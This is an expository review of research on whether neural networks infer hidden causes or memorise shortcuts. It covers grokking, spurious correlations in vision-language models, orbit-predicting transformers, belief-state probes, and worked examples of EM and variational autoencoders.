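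This argument is about new data from the same distribution, whereas the shortcut problem appears when the distribution changes. Whether memorising helps also depends on the detail. Memorising a rare breed's unusual horns is useful because they will appear in other photographs of that breed. Memorising a fence post that won't reappear is harmless only if the classifier has also learned the animal's shape.

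Bayat and colleagues show the difference in a regression task with noisy data, varying only the strength of the details unique to each example. With weak details, the model learns the true curve and uses the details to fit the leftover noise, so its predictions on new data stay accurate. With details ten times as strong, it fits the data through the details and learns the curve only partly. With no such details, it distorts the curve to pass through every noisy point. Training proceeds the same way in each case, and the kind of memorisation can be identified only by testing on held-out data.

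A model can also later learn a general rule from examples it has memorised. *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) describes a two-stage method in which language models first memorise data, then generalise from it after fine-tuning that gives the data meaning.

### When a rule replaces memorised examples

In some experiments, a network first reproduces its training examples and learns the rule behind them only much later. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking". It can result from training longer on the same data or from adding data. In *Sample-efficient learning with Dense Associative Memories*, Lucas and Krotov (2026) analyse the effect of adding data in a model simple enough for exact calculations.

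The data are strings of bits that obey parity checks. Each check covers a few positions and requires an even number of 1s among them. One simulation uses 80-bit strings and about 60 checks of four positions each, which allow about a million valid strings. The model, called a dense associative memory, stores one number for every possible set of four positions. The number is 1 if the count of 1s in those positions was even in every training string, −1 if it was always odd, and near 0 if it was even in about half of them. Given a new string, the model flips bits one at a time if doing so makes the string fit these numbers better.

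The true checks always have the value 1, but with few training strings the false checks can have large values by chance, and together they outweigh the true ones. If the model starts from an unseen valid string, it usually flips bits until it reaches a training string. With enough training strings, the chance values shrink, the true checks outweigh the false ones, and the model leaves new valid strings unchanged.

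The number of strings needed depends on how the model treats weak regularities. If it keeps them all, the number grows roughly with the cube of the string length when each check covers four bits. If it sets small values to zero, the number grows only with the logarithm of the length. In the strictest version, the model discards a set of positions as soon as its parity changes. There are 1,581,580 sets of four positions, and the first string can't eliminate any of them. Each later string eliminates about half of the remaining false ones, leaving about 1,500 after 11 strings and one or two after 21. While many false checks remain, they overlap so much that removing half of them allows hardly any new strings. The change from memorising to generalising is therefore abrupt.

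Lucas and Krotov also hid some of the bits. Suppose a hidden bit appears in three checks, each with a different group of three visible bits. Each group must have the same parity as the hidden bit, so any two groups have equal parity. This gives three checks on the visible bits, one for each pair of groups, with six bits in each. When the model finds three such checks, it adds a latent variable, fills in its value for every training string, and replaces the long checks with three shorter ones, each containing the latent variable and three visible bits. Lucas and Krotov prove that for suitable random checks this recovers every hidden bit, provided only a small fraction of the bits are hidden.

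The data are very favourable to the model, however. It stores the same kind of relation that generated the strings, and each relation either holds in all of them or is no better than chance. Nothing in the data resembles a background that matches the animal 90% of the time. Such a relation would have a value of 0.8, so the model would keep it under the cut-off of 0.2 used in one of the simulations. The strictest version would discard it at the first exception, but would also discard a true check after a single corrupted string. The result therefore explains how an exact rule can emerge from chance regularities as data accumulate, but not when a network will give up a useful shortcut.

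### Larger models and more data

Large pretrained models have seen far more varied images than the classifiers in these experiments, which might make them less dependent on backgrounds. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 models trained on images and their captions. The models classify an image by finding the description that fits it best, with no training on the task itself. In one test, they classified hair colour, which correlates with gender. In another, UrbanCars, they classified cars as urban or country types, and both the background and a second object in the picture could mislead them.

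Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, where the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.68. The correlation between size and worst-group accuracy was 0.48 on hair colour and only 0.05 on UrbanCars. In 26 comparisons between models that differed only in size, the larger model was on average 2.6 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet but 4.2 points less accurate on the worst group in UrbanCars, though it did better on that group about as often as it did worse. Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars correlated more strongly with the amount of training data, at 0.41.

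Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful data selection. Models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size. They attribute the gap to curation alone, but these averages mix different model designs, and results from other pairs of datasets are less consistent. Models trained on filtered and unfiltered billion-image sets from the same source both averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars, but on hair colour they averaged 81.1% with filtering and 52.7% without.

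None of these models had more than 3.6 billion parameters, and they weren't trained on the tasks, so they had no labelled exceptions to memorise. The study therefore measures how far pretrained models rely on shortcuts, not whether pretraining stops a model from memorising exceptions during later training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on questions about images, using 124 misleading patterns, and found that even the best models of the time often relied on these patterns. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples improved results on patterns that the training hadn't covered, but lowered overall performance. One possible reason is that the background is still useful evidence when an animal is hard to see, so a model that relies on it less will get some of those images wrong.

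## Whether prediction alone recovers the hidden cause

A photograph shows an animal's shape, even if a classifier relies on the grass in the background instead, but a list of planets' positions doesn't include the mass of their star. The mass affects how fast the planets move, so a network that predicts their positions well must account for it somehow. Good predictions don't reveal how, because a network could make the same predictions by computing a posterior over the hidden cause or by using a long enough lookup table. To find out, researchers train networks on data whose hidden causes they already know. Some then test the networks' behaviour on new tasks, while others look for the hidden cause in the networks' activations. The networks have mostly done badly on the new tasks, but researchers have usually found the hidden cause in the activations.

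### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded only coordinates, not masses, at intervals of a week or six months. They rounded the coordinates into 7,000 bins per axis to make tokens, then trained a transformer, the design behind most large language models, to predict the next token in each system's sequence. The model had 109 million parameters. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in positions. Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from repeating the last known position.

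Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately, because he had found that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravitation explains the ellipses and covers other problems too. It gives the force between two bodies with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

If the transformer had learned something like this law, it should need only a few examples to learn to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning it (training it further) on the true force at 1% of the points on the orbits of our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

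They then fine-tuned it on 9,000 simulated two-body systems and tested it on 1,000 others. The training data included the force at two moments in each test system. Masses don't change along an orbit, so only the distance varied within each system. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to find out what law the predictions followed. For five samples of 1,000 predictions, the search returned five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five don't contain the distance. Vafa and colleagues also ran the search on the predictions of an "oracle", a simple nearest-neighbour method that had the true masses, positions and velocities. It recovered Newton's law from all five oracle samples.

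Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The transformer clearly failed to learn forces, but the five formulas are weaker evidence that it learned five laws. All of the samples came from one fine-tuned network. If no short formula describes that network's predictions, the search will fit the quirks of each sample and return a different bad formula every time. The oracle's task was also easier because it didn't have to infer the masses.

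In the main simulations, no amount of training on positions could reveal a planet's mass. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is harder to move by the same proportion, so its mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues also tried a version with two bodies of similar mass circling their common centre, where the positions do depend on both masses. The transformer still did poorly, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/e^r, so missing information is a less likely explanation for the failure.

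The researchers also gave three large language models (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the positions from five solar systems, with ten force values for each, without mentioning that the values were forces. Most predictions were poor. This was a small test of models from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Testing what a network finds easy to learn

Predicting forces is only one new task, and a network might fail at it for reasons specific to that task. Vafa and colleagues designed a more general test, the inductive bias probe, which uses many small invented tasks.

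Suppose a walker moves along a line with five positions, and the data record only its steps: left, right or stay. The position is the hidden state. The walker can't step left from the first position or right from the last. Vafa and colleagues first trained networks to predict the next step. They then gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a copy of the network on 100 labelled sequences and recorded its predictions for other sequences. They repeated this 100 times with new labels.

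A network that learns in terms of positions should give the same prediction for any two sequences that end at the same position, however different the steps. It should often give different predictions for sequences that end at different positions. With m(x) as the fine-tuned copy's prediction for sequence x, the two scores are:

Same-state score: P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in the same state)

Different-state score: 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′) | x and x′ end in different states)

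Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both are needed because a network that always answers 0 gets a perfect score on the first measure and a score of zero on the second.

They also applied the probe to Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on an 8 × 8 board. The data list only the squares played, so the hidden state is the resulting board. For the probe, they used reorderings of the same opening moves, because otherwise a network could have scored well just by checking whether two games contained the same moves.

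| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same state | Othello, different states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Of the five designs, the transformer did worst on the line. The other four carry a memory from one step to the next, which suits a task that amounts to keeping count. All five did well when the line had only two positions, and their scores fell as it got longer.

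Before fine-tuning, every network's top choice of move in Othello was legal more than 99% of the time. The figure for the line was 100%, but this means little because staying put is always legal. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. To check, they split the different-state score by whether the two boards in a pair had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 when the legal moves differed and 0.46 when they were the same. All five networks showed such a gap, both in Othello and on the line, where the three middle positions allow the same steps. When they fine-tuned a Mamba network to reproduce the whole board, its boards often had wrong squares but still allowed the same legal moves as the true board.

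The original networks must have kept some information about the differences between boards that allow the same moves, because those boards can allow different moves a few turns later. A network that discarded all the differences would soon start producing illegal moves. The fine-tuned copies seem to have made little use of this information.

The networks did make some use of the board. When asked to judge which colour had more pieces on it, a transformer already trained on Othello moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one trained from scratch. But the earlier training didn't raise the same transformer's probe scores. Its same-state score was about 0.70 with or without that training, and its different-state score was lower with it (0.62 against 0.84). The scores also depend on the number of fine-tuning examples. With 10 examples instead of 100, the transformer's two Othello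 scores were 0.86 and 0.36, and with 500 they were 0.58 and 0.85. The probe results are better evidence that these networks don't learn purely in terms of the board than that they ignore it.

### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether the orbit result was due to how Vafa and colleagues had trained the network, and tested three changes.

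A network that divides each coordinate axis into 7,000 bins starts with an unrelated random vector for each bin, so it has to learn from data that neighbouring bins are close together. Liu and colleagues found that the network Vafa and colleagues had released had only partly learned this. The best linear readout of the vectors recovered the coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Such a network can't reliably compute the distance between two bodies, let alone divide by its square. Using far fewer bins helps, and so does using the raw coordinates instead.

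Raw coordinates cause a different problem. The network bases each prediction partly on its own earlier ones, so small errors build up until a planet falls into its star or flies off. Liu and colleagues reduced the buildup by adding random noise to the past positions during training. With the right amount of noise, raw coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

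Neither change led the network to represent forces. What did was limiting how far back it could look. Liu and colleagues searched the network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, for linear readouts of two kinds of quantity:

| Past positions available | R² for the shape of the ellipse | R² for the force |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | about 0.9 |
| 2 | about 0.9 | 0.999 |

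With a long history, the network can fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue the curve, as Kepler might have done. Two points are too few for that, but they are enough for Newton's method. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

and the acceleration comes from the force. The network with the long history made the better predictions, however. Anyone choosing between the two by accuracy would have rejected the one that represented forces.

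The experiment also leaves out the hidden cause. Every orbit in Liu and colleagues' data has a star of the same mass, so the force depends only on the planet's position. If the mass varied, the network would need at least three positions to measure how sharply the path bends. Limiting it to two, the change that led it to represent forces here, would then make accurate prediction impossible. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear readouts and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. Their work convincingly explains part of the original failure, the poor map of space, and shows that training choices affect which description of an orbit a network learns. It doesn't show a transformer inferring an unseen mass and applying Newton's law to it. Vafa and colleagues mention a 2023 network that did recover Newton's law of gravitation from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion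 into it.

### Copying the nearest video

The orbit network failed when the task changed, but video models can fail even at the task they trained on when only the objects' speed changes. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) generated simple videos of balls moving, colliding or falling, and trained models to continue each video from its first three frames. No single frame shows a ball's velocity, but three are enough to work it out.

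A model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos of a ball moving at constant speed, had an average velocity error of 0.012 for speeds and sizes within the training range. This is almost as low as the 0.010 error from measuring velocities in the true videos. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427. Neither more data nor a larger model reduced this error, although the model only had to learn that the ball keeps moving at the same speed.

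Kang and colleagues found that the models were imitating the nearest training video. In one experiment they trained a model on fast balls, with mirror-image copies so that balls moved in both directions. When they gave it a slow ball, the ball could reverse direction after the first few frames, although nothing had hit it. They also found that colour counted most in finding the nearest case, followed by size, velocity and then shape. For example, a model that had seen only red balls and blue squares turned a red square into a ball, which suggests that it matched colour before shape.

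More data did help with new combinations of familiar objects. In scenes with four objects drawn from a set of eight, the share of physically implausible videos fell from 67% to 10% as the training set grew from 600,000 to 6 million videos. This fits the idea that the model stores special cases. With enough of them, a new combination is usually close to a stored one, but a speed well outside the training range is still far from them all.

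Kang and colleagues trained small models from scratch, and commercial video models have improved a great deal since. *Can World Simulators Reason?* (2025) reports that Google's Veo-3 generated a basketball bouncing downstairs with realistic gravity and momentum, though this is a single example mentioned in passing. *Physically Viable World Models* (2026) compared video generation with a physics simulator on two simple collisions, a ball with a cup and a ball with two blocks of jelly. It concludes that even the best video models can't replace simple simulators where accurate motion matters. A survey, *World Models* (2026), similarly says that the models learn regularities that usually accompany physical laws, such as objects falling, but don't enforce the laws themselves.

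Some of the shortfall comes from training rather than from what the models can represent. In *PISA Experiments* (2025), extra training on simulated videos of dropped objects made video models better at predicting real falls, though the improvement was larger on simulated ones.

### Networks that track a hidden state

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from looking inside networks. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers on sequences from processes with three to five hidden states. The best possible predictor of such a process maintains a belief, which is the posterior over the hidden states, and updates it after each symbol:

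new belief in state j ∝ Σ_i (old belief in state i) × P(emit the symbol and move to j | i)

In the even process, where 1s come in blocks of even length, the belief before any symbols are observed is 2/3 for state A and 1/3 for state B. After a 1, it is 1/2 for each, and after a second 1, it returns to 2/3 and 1/3. After a 0, the state is certainly A.

One of the processes Shai and colleagues used, called Mess3, has three hidden states. Each belief about the current state can be plotted as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state, and the possible beliefs form a fractal. The researchers recorded 64 activations for each input and fitted a linear map from these to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, even on the 80% of inputs left out of the fitting. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled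 which belief went with which input before fitting the map, it sent every point to the centre of the triangle, so the fractal was not an artefact of the fitting.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a network that kept only what it needed to predict the next symbol could discard it, but would then be unable to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's representations of different pasts closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95), but not distances between the correct next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network distinguished pasts that lead to the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The beliefs were spread across layers, and could be read from all the layers together but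 not from the final layer alone.

Shai and colleagues tested whether the beliefs are present in the network, but not whether the network updates them by Bayes' rule. They expect that games or natural language would involve too many possible beliefs for the activations to hold, so a network would have to compress them.

Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, point out that work of this kind has tested models on cases from the training data and has not always intervened on the representations it found. Their experiment tests cases outside the training data and intervenes on the representations. The set-up resembles an illness with two symptoms. The data consist of triplets of symbols, one for a cause and one for each of its two effects, in random order. The cause and each effect have two possible values, and an effect matches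 its cause with probability 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on the context. Each context has its own six symbols, so nothing in the symbols themselves indicates that the contexts work alike. In one context, the researchers removed every training example in which the cause came after both effects.

The correct answers for the missing cases follow from Bayes' rule. If each effect matches the cause with probability 0.8, seeing one effect makes the matching value of the cause four times as likely as the other value. Two effects that agree make it 16 times as likely, which is a probability of about 94%, and two that disagree cancel out. Mohammadpour and Franke trained 45 transformers with only 4,051 parameters each. On the missing cases, the transformers' predictions moved in the right direction, but not far enough when two effects agreed. Their error there was about ten times their overall average,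 though far below that of a random baseline.

The researchers then found a direction in the activations that encodes which value of the cause the evidence favours, and shifted the activations along it. The predictions for the cause and for the effect not yet seen both changed, by amounts roughly consistent with each other under Bayes' rule. This is stronger evidence than a readout because it shows that the network's predictions depend on this encoded belief about the cause.

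The cause in these data is only partly hidden, because it appears as a symbol in the triplets. By the column test, it is an observed variable that is missing at the moment of prediction. Mohammadpour and Franke leave causes that never appear in the data for future work. They add that the data cannot establish which variable is the cause, since a chain from one effect through the "cause" to the other would produce the same triplets. They also say that the results don't transfer directly to large models. For each network, they kept the version that came closest to the exact Bayesian answers on validation data, which makes Bayesian behaviour more likely to be found.

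### Decoding the steps of a program

In *Latent Causal Probing* (2024), Jin and Rinard trained a language model with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that steer a robot around an 8 × 8 grid. Each example gave the grid before and after the program ran, but the hidden states, the grids in between, never appeared in the training text. The finished model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new before-and-after pairs.

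Jin and Rinard then trained small readout networks to recover the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced a rock after each step, using only the language model's activations. A flexible readout might learn to simulate the robot by itself, and its accuracy would then not be evidence about the language model. As a control, they invented different meanings for the commands, so that "turn right" meant turn left, "turn left" meant move, and "move" meant turn right, and trained a second readout to recover the resulting states. This task is equally hard, but nothing in the language model's training would lead it to represent the answers. Jin and Rinard therefore count only the difference in accuracy between the two readouts as evidence that the language model represents the robot's state.

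The control makes a large difference to the result. For states at steps where training programs sometimes ended, the most flexible readout was right 51% of the time, and about 15 percentage points of that was due to the language model. For earlier and later steps it was right 58% of the time, but only about 7 points were due to the language model, so the higher accuracy was weaker evidence. With another control, which only swapped left and right, the difference was about zero. Jin and Rinard explain that this swap usually just reflects the robot's path, which makes the true and false answers too alike to separate, and they argue that one suitable control with a positive result is enough. The model does seem to have learned something about the intermediate grids, but much less than the raw accuracies suggest. Every example also included grids of the same kind at its start and end, so the model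 didn't have to discover that there was a grid.

In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues directly asked large language models about the hidden cause. In one of five tasks, they fine-tuned a model on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then state that the city was Paris and answer other questions about it, with no examples in the prompt and no written reasoning. Models trained only on the results of individual coin tosses could state whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of x and f(x), could define the function f and calculate its inverse.

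The models correctly answered new questions about the city, which is close to the use that Vafa and colleagues were looking for. But they had learned about Paris, biased coins and common functions before the experiment. They had to identify which familiar thing fitted the data, whereas the orbit network started with no concept of mass or force. Treutlein and colleagues also report that the ability to infer such things is unreliable, especially in smaller models and for more complex structures.

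### Why a network may not use what it encodes

Shai and colleagues and Vafa and colleagues both mention that other researchers have decoded the Othello board from transformers trained on lists of moves. In the inductive bias probe, however, such networks often gave different predictions for the same board. These findings are compatible because a state can be decoded from a network that doesn't use it to learn.

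A readout is itself a trained model. If a clinic network stores only a patient's number of symptoms, a flexible readout can convert that number into the probability of illness, even though the network never computes the probability. Vafa and colleagues make the general point that when several descriptions of the state can be decoded from the same activations, decoding can't show which of them the network uses. Interventions like Mohammadpour and Franke's can show this, but only for the predictions the network was trained to make. They don't test what the network would use to learn a different task from 100 examples.

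The information may also be present in an inconvenient form. By Kepler's third law, the mass M of a star follows from the size a of a planet's orbit (half its longest diameter) and the time T that the planet takes to go round:

M = 4π²a³ / (G T²)

A network that encodes the ellipse and the period therefore has enough information to determine the star's mass, even if it doesn't represent mass itself. To predict the star's pull, it would have to cube the ellipse's semi-major axis, then divide by the square of the period and the square of the distance. A network that already encodes the force only needs to output it. Fine-tuning on a few examples is much more likely to succeed with the second network, although both might predict orbits equally well. This may partly explain the failure in the orbit experiment, but Liu and colleagues found the ellipses in their own networks, not in the one that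 Vafa and colleagues trained.

Which layer holds the information could matter too. In the process with two random bits, the final layer had lost distinctions that didn't affect the next symbol, although the layers taken together still contained them. Fine-tuning usually starts from the final layer's output. If an Othello network's final layer contains little beyond the legal moves, a fine-tuned copy would tend to treat boards with the same legal moves alike, even if earlier layers encode every square. Fine-tuning from earlier layers could test this.

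The problems also differ in size. Shai and colleagues' processes had at most five hidden states, and Vafa and colleagues' networks also did well on a line with two positions. Othello has vastly more board positions than a network has activations, so the network must compress them, and training on next moves favours keeping the information that affects those moves.

In the clinic, one could retrain a network on a few patients from an outbreak to test whether it uses the hidden illness to make its predictions. The network might correct its estimate of how common the illness is, or it might relearn each combination of symptoms separately. Decoding the illness from the network before retraining wouldn't show which it would do.

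## How a model learns a variable that is never observed

The clinic calculations so far started from known probabilities, such as an 80% chance of fever in an ill patient. A learner has to estimate these probabilities from records that have no column for the illness. With that column, it could count how many ill patients had a fever, and with the probabilities, it could work out who was probably ill. Since it has neither, it can guess one, use the guess to estimate the other, and repeat.

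### Two coins

Expectation-maximisation (EM) is the standard method of this kind. Suppose somebody has two coins, A and B, with different unknown chances of landing heads. They pick a coin at random, toss it ten times and write down the number of heads but not which coin they used. They do this five times and get 9, 8, 7, 5 and 3 heads. The coin used in each set is the latent variable.

EM needs a starting guess for each coin's probability of heads, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. Each head then makes A 1.5 times as likely relative to B, and each tail makes it 1.5 times less likely. A set with eight heads and two tails therefore favours A by 1.5⁶, or 11.4 to 1, which is a posterior of 92%. EM assigns 92% of the set's heads and tails to A and the remaining 8% to B.

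| Heads in set | Posterior for A | A's heads | A's tails | B's heads | B's tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 96% | 8.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 8 | 92% | 7.4 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 7 | 84% | 5.8 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Total | | 24.9 | 9.0 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

Computing these posteriors is the expectation step. The maximisation step re-estimates each coin's probability of heads from its share of the tosses, which gives 24.9/33.8 = 0.74 for A and 7.1/16.2 = 0.44 for B. The next update gives 0.78 and 0.44, and the estimates settle at about 0.80 and 0.44. At those values, there is still a 25% chance that the set with seven heads came from B.

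No EM update can make the recorded data less probable under the model. For the clinic, EM would compute each patient's posterior probability of illness, then count a patient at 88% as 0.88 of an ill patient and 0.12 of a healthy one.

### The variational bound

For two coins the posterior takes one line of arithmetic, but for more complicated latent variables nobody may be able to compute it exactly. A learner can then use an approximation, q(z | x), which is any distribution over the latent values z for a record x. Whatever q is, the following holds:

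log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The left-hand side is the log-probability that the model assigns to the record, which training is meant to increase. The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts the record given a value of z, averaged over values drawn from q. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much q differs from the prior p(z), the distribution of z before the record is observed, and is zero when the two are equal. The whole right-hand side is called the variational bound.

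Take a clinic patient with a fever and a cough. The prior probability of illness is 10%, and the model gives this pair of symptoms a probability of 0.073, whose base-2 logarithm is −3.776. Three choices of q give different bounds:

| Probability of illness under q | Prediction term | KL | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (the prior) | −6.044 | 0 | −6.044 |
| 88% (the exact posterior) | −1.384 | 2.392 | −3.776 |
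| 100% | −0.644 | 3.322 | −3.966 |

A q that is certain of the illness predicts the symptoms best, but that certainty increases the KL term by more than it improves the prediction. The bound equals the true log-probability only when q is the exact posterior. For any other q, the bound is lower by exactly q's KL divergence from the posterior, so raising it moves q towards the posterior as well as making the data more probable. EM raises the bound in two alternating steps. The expectation step sets q to the exact posterior, and the maximisation step changes the model's probabilities while q stays fixed.

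A variational autoencoder, or VAE, trains two neural networks on this bound at once. The decoder turns a list of latent numbers into a record, such as an image. The exact posterior would require an integral over every possible list, so the second network, the encoder, estimates it. In the common version that Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, analyse, the encoder reads a record and outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each latent number. The prior is a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, which gives the KL term a simple formula:

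KL = ½ Σ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A latent number with μ = 2 and σ = 0.5 adds a penalty of 3.3 bits (converted from natural logarithms). One with μ = 0 and σ = 1 adds no penalty, but it carries no information if the encoder gives those values for every record. During training, the VAE draws latent numbers from the encoder's distribution, decodes them, compares the result with the original record and adjusts the encoder and decoder by gradient descent.

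Amortisation means using one encoder for all records instead of solving for each posterior separately. *λ-VAE* (2026) describes the VAE as one of the first methods to estimate posteriors this way. Amortisation is fast, but poor estimates from the encoder lower the bound even when the decoder is correct.

### Bad starting points and the wrong number of values

EM can stop at a poor answer. If the starting guesses for the two coins are equal, every posterior is 50%, both estimates become 32/50 = 0.64, and they never separate. Unequal guesses can also fail. Suppose three coins land heads 10%, 50% and 90% of the time, and each set has 1,000 tosses. From guesses of 0.3, 0.85 and 0.95, the estimate that started at 0.3 ends up covering both of the first two coins, while the other two estimates share the third coin's tosses. This is a local optimum. A much better answer exists, but no small change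 to the estimates improves the fit. The usual remedy is to run EM from many starting points and keep the result that makes the data most probable. (Several answers may also fit equally well, if only because A and B can swap names.)

Someone also has to choose how many values the latent variable can take. Fit alone is a poor guide because adding another coin never makes the best fit worse, provided the model also learns how often each coin is used. With one coin per set, the model can store the five results. With too little data, even two coins may be hard to justify. The 50 tosses in the example are about a third as probable under a single coin with a 0.64 chance of heads as under the best two coins, which is weak evidence for the second coin.

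Ried, Eva and colleagues (2019), in *How a minimal learning agent can infer the existence of unobserved variables*, describe a learner that encounters 27 objects, identified only by number, and predicts the outcomes of six experiments. Two experiments depend on an object's mass, two on its charge and two on its size. These properties are hidden from the learner, and each has three possible values. One version of the learner links objects directly to outcomes, so it can only memorise pairs. Another has nine unlabelled intermediate nodes, enough to represent every value of every property. Only the version with intermediate nodes did better than chance on tests of generalisation, and its connections formed patterns that could stand for mass, charge and size. In preliminary tests, having fewer than nine nodes was a serious obstacle, while having more than nine only slowed learning slightly. However,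 the researchers chose nine because they already knew how many properties and values there were, which is unknown in most real problems.

### When the decoder does not need the latent variable

A VAE can also learn to leave its latent variable unused. Suppose a decoder for the clinic predicts the symptoms in order, and each prediction can use the earlier symptoms. Like the earlier clinic model without the illness, this decoder can reproduce the records exactly, so the latent variable can't improve its predictions. If the encoder sets q equal to the prior, the KL term is zero and the bound is as high as it can be. Using the latent variable can't raise the bound further, and any error in the encoder would then lower it.

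This failure is called posterior collapse. The model predicts ordinary patients perfectly but has learned nothing about illness, so its tables are wrong during an outbreak.

*Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015) reports collapse in almost every straightforward attempt to train a VAE on text. The decoder predicted each word from the words before it, and once it stopped using the latent variable, hardly any gradient reached the encoder to reverse the change. *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016) explains this by showing that maximising the bound is equivalent to minimising the length of a message that transmits the latent values and then the record given those values. The model uses the latent variable only if this two-part message is efficient, and when the decoder already predicts the record well, the latent variable can do little to shorten the message.

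Collapse can happen with a weak decoder too. Li and colleagues studied decoders that use the latent numbers to predict each part of a record separately, with a fixed amount of random noise. They found that collapse occurs approximately when the variance of the noise exceeds the variance of the data in every direction. In a test on artificial data whose largest variance was 1, the KL term fell to zero once the noise variance reached 1. Such a decoder can't reproduce correlations by itself, but it treats all the variation in the data as noise.

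One common remedy, KL annealing, multiplies the KL term by a weight that starts near zero and rises to one, so that the decoder learns to use the latent variable before the loss penalizes its use. Another, called free bits, reserves a minimum amount of information for each latent number. *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) rejects free bits for a model whose predictor has another good source of information about its target, arguing that forcing the latent variable to carry more than the predictor can use would add noise instead of structure. So although a KL term above zero rules out complete collapse, it isn't evidence that the latent variable corresponds to a hidden cause. *Toward Architecture-Agnostic Local Control of Posterior Collapse in VAEs* (Song, Kim and Lee, 2025) argues that the key to avoiding collapse is identifiability,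 which is a separate problem from fitting.

### Inventing an unseen sensor

In the clinic example, the modeller decided to add the illness to the model. The Apperception Engine, a program presented in *Making sense of sensory input* (Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2019), determines automatically whether to add unobserved objects or properties. It searches for a short set of logical rules that reproduces a sequence of sensor readings.

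In one puzzle, two sensors, a and b, are each on or off at ten time steps, with some readings missing:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | ? | off | on | on | ? | on | on | off | on | ? |
| b | ? | on | off | on | on | off | on | on | ? | ? |

Evans and colleagues compare three theories that fit the data. The size of a theory is the number of facts it assumes at the start plus the number of conditions and conclusions in its rules.

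- Each sensor cycles through three hidden states, two of them "on" and one "off". This costs 16.
- There is a third, unseen sensor, c. The three form a ring, and at each step every sensor takes the value its left-hand neighbour had before. This costs 12.
- The sensors move around three unseen cells, two black and one white, and are on when they are in a black cell. This costs 17.

The second theory needs six starting facts, including c's value and position, but only two rules: "on" passes to the right, and so does "off". The unseen sensor takes less to describe than the rules it replaces. The theory also implies the missing readings. For example, sensor a must have been off at step 5, and both sensors should be on at step 10.

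The rules can't mention particular objects, so the program can't write a rule that applies only to sensor a. It could still store special cases by inventing a new hidden property for every time step, and Evans and colleagues prove that a theory of this kind always exists. For one sensor that alternates between on and off for seven steps, such a theory would have a cost of 28, whereas a theory with the rules "on becomes off" and "off becomes on" has a cost of 5. Hidden properties can therefore be used to memorise cases as easily as to express general rules, and here the program chooses the general rules because their cost is lower.

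A wrong reading poses the same danger. When Evans and colleagues gave the program 20 readings that were identical except at step 3, it added three hidden properties to count the steps up to the exception. A second version of the program can leave readings unexplained, subject to a penalty. It was still 88% accurate when 30% of the readings were wrong, but on clean data it needed sequences of about 30 steps to reach full accuracy, compared with 10 for the original.

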